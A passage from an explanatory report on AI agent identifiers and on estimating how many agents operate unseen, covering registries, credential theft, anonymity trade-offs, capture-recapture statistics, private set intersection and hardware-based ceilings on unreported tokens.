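Unlike a total, an identifier can help an investigator find out who is responsible for a particular event. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a person who uses an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several others, perhaps through different deployers, and each gives the phone company an ID that links back to the first agent. When victims complain, the phone company finds the IDs in its call records. Police can then ask the deployers for their logs and follow the links to the person who started the scam.

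Chan and colleagues accept, however, that the police could trace the agents' IP addresses through internet companies, so IDs might only save time. They also acknowledge that the scammer could avoid passing on IDs by running the agents without a deployer. The phone company would then have to refuse service to agents without IDs, which again requires it to recognise an agent.

Identifiers are more clearly useful when an honest person's agent malfunctions. If Ben's agent starts flooding shops with faulty orders, any of the shops could use its registration to contact him. If the agent weren't registered, they could block its IP address, but Ben might not find out why, and the agent could keep sending faulty orders to other shops.

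Finding the operator doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a legal analysis, argues that conventional monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret. It calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including for liability. If Ben told his agent only to buy headphones, a court would still have to decide whether he was responsible for the faulty orders.

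### Stolen and borrowed identifiers

If attackers can steal identifiers, an investigator may accuse the wrong person. *IDs for AI Systems* considers three kinds of attack: altering an ID on its way to the service, forging one in a trusted issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption in transit protects against alteration, and digital signatures make forgery difficult. Stopping someone from reusing a genuine ID is harder, because the service also needs evidence that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it.

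NIST describes the same weakness in many credentials that agents use today. Anyone who copies an ordinary API key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer methods require the sender to also prove that it holds a secret cryptographic key. That makes a stolen credential much less useful, although someone who takes over Ben's computer may be able to steal the secret key too.

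Ben could lend his agent's identifier to Carl even if it is well protected. Chan and colleagues think that people may hesitate to lend identifiers because the borrower could damage the identifier's reputation. That risk may not deter someone who registers an agent only to sell its identifier. Ben could also use his agent to buy something for Carl, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

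Lending an ID harms attribution more than it harms a count of agents. If Carl's agent visits a shop with Ben's ID, the shop will correctly record an agent's visit but will give investigators the wrong name. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that an ID not be the only evidence in an investigation. Innocent people may lack the money or expertise to show that an ID system is wrong.

### Foreign operators

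A country would struggle to enforce a registration law against operators abroad. If the most active Cairn hacker lived outside the four countries where the targets were, those countries might have had no practical way to punish the hacker for not registering.

A refusal rule reaches further because it applies to the service, so an American shop can ask every declared agent for an identifier, wherever its operator lives. But the shop would have to decide which foreign registries to trust. If it accepted a registry that never checked names, an attacker could register there. If it accepted only American registries, it would shut out many legitimate foreign customers. Identity checks on cloud customers face a similar problem when people can rent machines from foreign companies.

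### Hobbyists and open-source developers

Registration could be a nuisance for a hobbyist who builds an agent over a weekend, while a large company could have staff to handle it. Both of Chan's proposals suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates for secure websites. Its software made HTTPS practical for small sites, and a similar service could let Ben request an identifier from within his agent framework.

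However, Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who they are. If agent registration were equally quick and anonymous, Carl could get an identifier as easily as Ben could, and an attacker could get a new one after every ban. This could improve the count of agents, because more operators would take part, but it would do little to help investigators identify who runs an agent. A registry that verified names would help them more, but it would require more effort from hobbyists and give them less privacy.

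A law could instead require the makers of agent frameworks to attach identifiers by default, but users could remove this feature from open-source frameworks, which anyone can edit. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how anyone would enforce this.

Strict rules could also push hobbyists towards large providers. If the most useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, Ben might give up on self-hosting. Provider telemetry would then cover a larger share of agents, but only because self-hosting had become impractical. Chan and colleagues worry that the certified companies might log too much or serve some users badly, such as people who need an agent that works in a less common language. To limit the burden, they suggest requiring identifiers only for a few high-risk services, such as scientific platforms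 that handle pathogens, or only for businesses above a certain size.

### Loss of anonymity

An identifier can expose an agent's user even if it doesn't contain a name, because companies could follow the same agent from site to site, much as they follow people with cookies. A government could also force a registry or deployer to reveal who owns the agent, or a hacker could steal the database.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) also warns that services might use the information to rank people. If fraud were more common among one group of users, a service might turn away innocent members of that group.

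One response is to show different information to different parties. A shop might learn only that a trusted registry had checked the operator. The registry would keep the operator's name and share it only with investigators who had a good reason to see it. This would protect Ben from curious shops, though he would still have to trust the registry.

Another option is to require identifiers only where an agent could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them for large financial transactions and for services used to contact people, such as phone companies. Ben's agent could then compare headphones anonymously, but he might have to identify it before it moved a large sum.

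Agents could also use a different identifier for each service, like the pseudonyms in a personhood credential. The three shops in the headphone job would then find it harder to combine their records and work out what Ben had been looking at, but they would also be more likely to count his agent three times.

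## Combining sources to estimate what none of them sees

Every observation point misses some agents, though not always the same ones. Each cell in this table shows, in order, whether the company counts the agent's activity, knows its purpose, and can tie it to a responsible person.

| Arrangement | Model provider | Cloud company renting out processors | Payment company | Website or other service |
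|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its maker's API | Yes / mostly / yes | No / no / no | Some / partly / usually | Some / partly / sometimes |
| Open-weight model hosted by a company | Yes / mostly / yes | No / no / no | Some / partly / usually | Some / partly / sometimes |
| Open-weight model on rented processors | No / no / no | Machines only / no / yes | Some / partly / usually | Some / partly / sometimes |
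| The same model on the operator's own machine | No / no / no | No / no / no | Some / partly / usually | Some / partly / sometimes |
| Framework on the operator's machine, model in the cloud | Yes / mostly / yes | No / no / no | Some / partly / usually | Some / partly / sometimes |

The answers for payment companies and websites are the same in every row because neither deals with the model. "Some" means the agents that buy something or visit a site and are recognised as agents. Even where the answer for attribution is "yes", the name found may be a reseller's or a false one.

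### Capture-recapture

To estimate how many fish are in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. Epidemiologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate the size of hard-to-reach groups, with lists of names in place of catches.

For two lists of sizes n1 and n2 that share m members,

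estimated total = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose a group of shops lists 400 agents that visited them, a card network lists 300 agents that bought something, and 60 agents are on both lists. A fifth of the card network's agents are on the shops' list, so the method assumes that the shops recorded a fifth of all agents:

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000.

The two lists contain 640 different agents, which leaves an estimated 1,360 that neither recorded.

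If there are also 1,000 self-hosted agents that only edit files on their owners' computers, they can't appear on either list, so the three numbers in the formula stay the same. The estimate is still 2,000, but the true total is 3,000. Capture-recapture can only estimate the number of missed agents that could have appeared on the lists.

### When the lists are not independent

The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't change an agent's chance of being on the other. Visa's scheme would break that assumption, because its approval gives an agent both a way to pay and a key that shops can recognise. If that raised the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate would fall to 1,000.

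Combining a model provider's accounts with a scan of exposed Ollama servers creates the opposite problem. Operators who run their own model have less need of a provider, so the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high, even though the two lists together cover both hosted and self-hosted models. If no agent were on both lists, the formula would require dividing by zero.

The estimate can be wrong when some agents are more likely to be recorded than others, even if neither list affects the other. Suppose 1,000 busy agents each have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and 1,000 quiet ones have a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 600 agents, with about 260 on both. The estimate would be about 1,385, although there are 2,000 agents and every one could have been recorded.

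Researchers who study drug use have faced the same difficulty. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan*, a study of the population in 2019, used three "captures": receiving a distinctive object, taking part in a first interview, and taking part in a second. The researchers used statistical models that allow for dependence between pairs of captures. A model can include or leave out dependence for each of the three pairs, so they had eight models to choose from.

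Researchers can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists are dependent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore strongly recommends using at least three, but found only one study that used three databases.

Even with a third list, researchers have to make an assumption. There are eight possible combinations of lists a person can be on, and researchers can count the people in all of them except the group on none. To estimate the size of that group, they usually assume that the dependence between any two lists is the same whether or not a person is on the third. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) show in *Recapture or Precapture?* that this assumption often fails when one service refers people directly to another, and that the resulting estimates can be seriously wrong. A card network that introduces its approved agents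 to shops would be making referrals of this kind.

### Matching the lists

Finding the 60 agents on both lists requires recognising the same agent in each. The shops might have IP addresses and signing keys, the card network has card numbers and its own tokens, and a model provider has customer accounts. Two of these sources can't reliably match their records unless they hold the same identifier.

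*Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) notes that matching must usually be perfect for capture-recapture to be unbiased. If the researchers found only 45 of the 60 shared agents, they would estimate 2,667 agents instead of 2,000. They could easily miss matches if an agent got a new identifier for each session, because an agent that compared prices on Monday and bought the headphones on Tuesday would look like two agents. The paper's method doesn't require deciding which records match, but it still requires comparing them.

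A permanent identifier shared by shops and payment companies would make it possible to match their lists, but it would bring back the traceability that supporters of aggregate statistics wanted to avoid. Using a different pseudonym at each site would prevent tracing but make the lists impossible to match.

Private set intersection offers a partial way out. It lets two organisations find what their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In a version described in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022), one organisation learns only the number of matches and the size of the other's list. One common way to count matches works roughly like this:

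1. The card network scrambles each identifier with a secret number and sends the results to the shops.
2. The shops scramble them again with their own secret number, shuffle them and send them back. They also send their own identifiers, scrambled once.
3. The card network applies its secret number to the shops' identifiers. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so an agent on both lists now has the same code on both.
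4. The card network counts the codes that match. Because of the shuffling, it can't tell which of its agents they belong to.

The two organisations could then put 400, 300 and 60 into the formula without exchanging names. But both would need to already hold the same identifier for each agent, and a government could demand the original lists. The calculation would also miss agents with no identifier.

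Even a count can expose someone. If the card network submitted a list with only one agent on it, a count of 1 would reveal that the agent had visited the shops. The network could disguise such a list by adding made-up entries. *Federated Analytics* (2023) describes an Apple system designed to count matches between a user's photos and known images of child sexual abuse, and to allow a report to a child-protection organisation once the count passed a threshold. That may be a good reason to identify someone, but it shows that a private matching system can also be used to trace people.

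Adding random noise to the answer gives more protection. *An Effective and Differentially Private Protocol for Secure Distributed Cardinality Estimation* (2023) uses this approach for a related task, counting the distinct people across several lists, such as hospitals' patient lists, without revealing who is on which. Noise makes the estimate less accurate, especially when the overlap is small. If noise changes an overlap of 60 by up to 5 in either direction, the estimate ranges from 1,846 to 2,182. If the true overlap is 6, the same noise gives estimates from about 11,000 to 120,000.

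### A ceiling from hardware

Another approach doesn't need lists of agents. Every token comes from a processor, so the world's processors set a limit on how many tokens models can handle:

unreported tokens ≤ processors in use × tokens per second × utilisation − tokens that providers report.

Utilisation here means the share of the processors' possible output that is used to run language models. Idle time, training and other kinds of AI reduce it.

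The research group Epoch AI uses chip makers' sales and other evidence to estimate the number of processors, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

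The speed is much less certain. Lambda, a cloud company, measured 53,400 to 60,200 tokens a second on four of Nvidia's GB300 chips running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Nvidia advertises 60,000 tokens a second on a single B200 chip running gpt-oss. These chips have roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the results are about 5,600 and 26,000 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, respectively. A much larger model would be slower, and the first column below assumes 500 tokens a second.

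There is no comparable worldwide figure for utilisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve its products. The world average is probably lower because many AI chips are used for other work, such as recommending videos. The table therefore uses an assumed range of 10% to 40%.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* gives reported token figures from October 2025. Google was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its services, and OpenAI's API was processing 6 billion a minute, or about 0.26 quadrillion a month.

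| | Large, slow models | Low estimate with gpt-oss | High estimate with gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents in use | 12 million | 12 million | 16 million |
| Tokens per second for each | 500 | 5,600 | 26,000 |
| Utilisation | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Possible tokens a month | 1.6 quadrillion | 17 quadrillion | 431 quadrillion |
| Reported tokens a month | 1.6 quadrillion | 1.6 quadrillion | 1.6 quadrillion |
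| Remainder | About zero | 16 quadrillion | 430 quadrillion |

The remainder could be anything from zero to 430 quadrillion, which is too wide a range for estimating the unseen share. The high figure isn't a strict ceiling, because 100% utilisation would give over 1,000 quadrillion. Better chip counts would barely narrow the range, since most of it comes from uncertainty about speed and utilisation.

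The figures also go out of date quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. An estimate of capacity based on the previous year's tokens per second would therefore be about 43% too low. Google's total reached over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its API traffic grew to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October.

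Comparing processors with processors is simpler. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That leaves 5.9 to 9.9 million for everyone and everything else. If all five estimates were at the same end of their 90% intervals, which is unlikely, the range would widen to 3.2 to 11.7 million.

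This remainder is narrower, but it doesn't measure self-hosting either. Epoch AI lists smaller model companies, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image generation, biology and robotics among its likely uses. Ownership data set a somewhat tighter limit on self-hosting on machines the operator owns. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, so other operators could have owned at most 29%, including smaller cloud companies' machines.

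The chip data also leave out much of the hardware that hobbyists use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated AI chips from five large designers, not the laptops that can run small models. Google's Gemma models are small enough for such devices, and Pichai (2026) reports in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that they have been downloaded over 900 million times. Any tokens they produce on these devices would have to be added to the ceiling.

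Even a precise figure for unreported tokens would not give the number of agents. Some of the tokens would come from chatbots, and others from providers that don't publish totals. The reported figure above excludes Anthropic, the Chinese labs and ChatGPT itself. One quadrillion tokens could cover about 11 billion headphone jobs, or 110 million jobs a hundred times as long. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, not how much people use the models.

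Estimates that start from hardware depend just as much on the choice of model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. These figures are estimates of hardware capacity, not of how many agents people will run.

### Asking developers and firms

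Surveys can reach people whose agents leave no outside record. SlashData's *Progression of how developers engage with AI* draws on responses from more than 47,000 professional software developers in six rounds of a global survey between early 2024 and early 2026. In the latest round, 67% of developers adding AI to applications used open models and 51% used closed ones, with many using both.

The 67% is a share of developers, not of agents, and it includes people who use open models through a hosting company. The sample consists of professionals, so it represents hobbyists poorly. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), an investment firm's survey of AI engineers, found that nearly half used open-weight models, almost all of them alongside closed ones. A developer who sends one request in a thousand to an open-weight model would count as a user in either survey.

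Other answers suggest that running the models is an obstacle. SlashData reports that developers using open models complained much more about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure costs than about the models' performance, and got them into production less often than closed models (51% against 63%). A hosting company would handle most of these problems, so some of these developers were probably self-hosting, but the percentages don't show how many.

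To estimate u in the bias formula, a survey would have to ask operators what share of their runs used a model on hardware they owned or rented, then weight each answer by the operator's number of runs. Suppose 900 developers each make 10 runs a day, 10% of them self-hosted, while 100 developers each make 1,000 runs a day, half of them self-hosted. The average developer self-hosts 14% of their runs, but 47% of all runs are self-hosted. A survey of firms would need the same weighting, since one large company could run more agents than all the small ones combined.

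Survey results also depend on who answers. The *State of Web Dev AI* survey collected responses from 7,258 developers in 2026. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes the survey's warning that people who already use AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

A survey could nevertheless help with capture-recapture by serving as the second list. The Afghan study's distinctive objects suggest how. Researchers could ask a random sample of operators whether their agent is on a particular registry, which would give them the overlap without matching any records. Suppose the registry has 400 agents, there are 3,000 agents in total, and each operator has one. If the survey reached the owners of the 1,000 file-editing agents as easily as everyone else, about 40 of 300 respondents would say that their agent was registered, and the estimate would be

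400 × 300 / 40 = 3,000.

A survey can include agents that the shops and the card network could never have recorded. It works only if people answer truthfully and those with registered agents are no more willing to take part than others. Hackers are unlikely to cooperate, and *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* warns that surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups. A good survey could therefore improve the estimate of how much activity is unseen but reveal little about how much of it is harmful.
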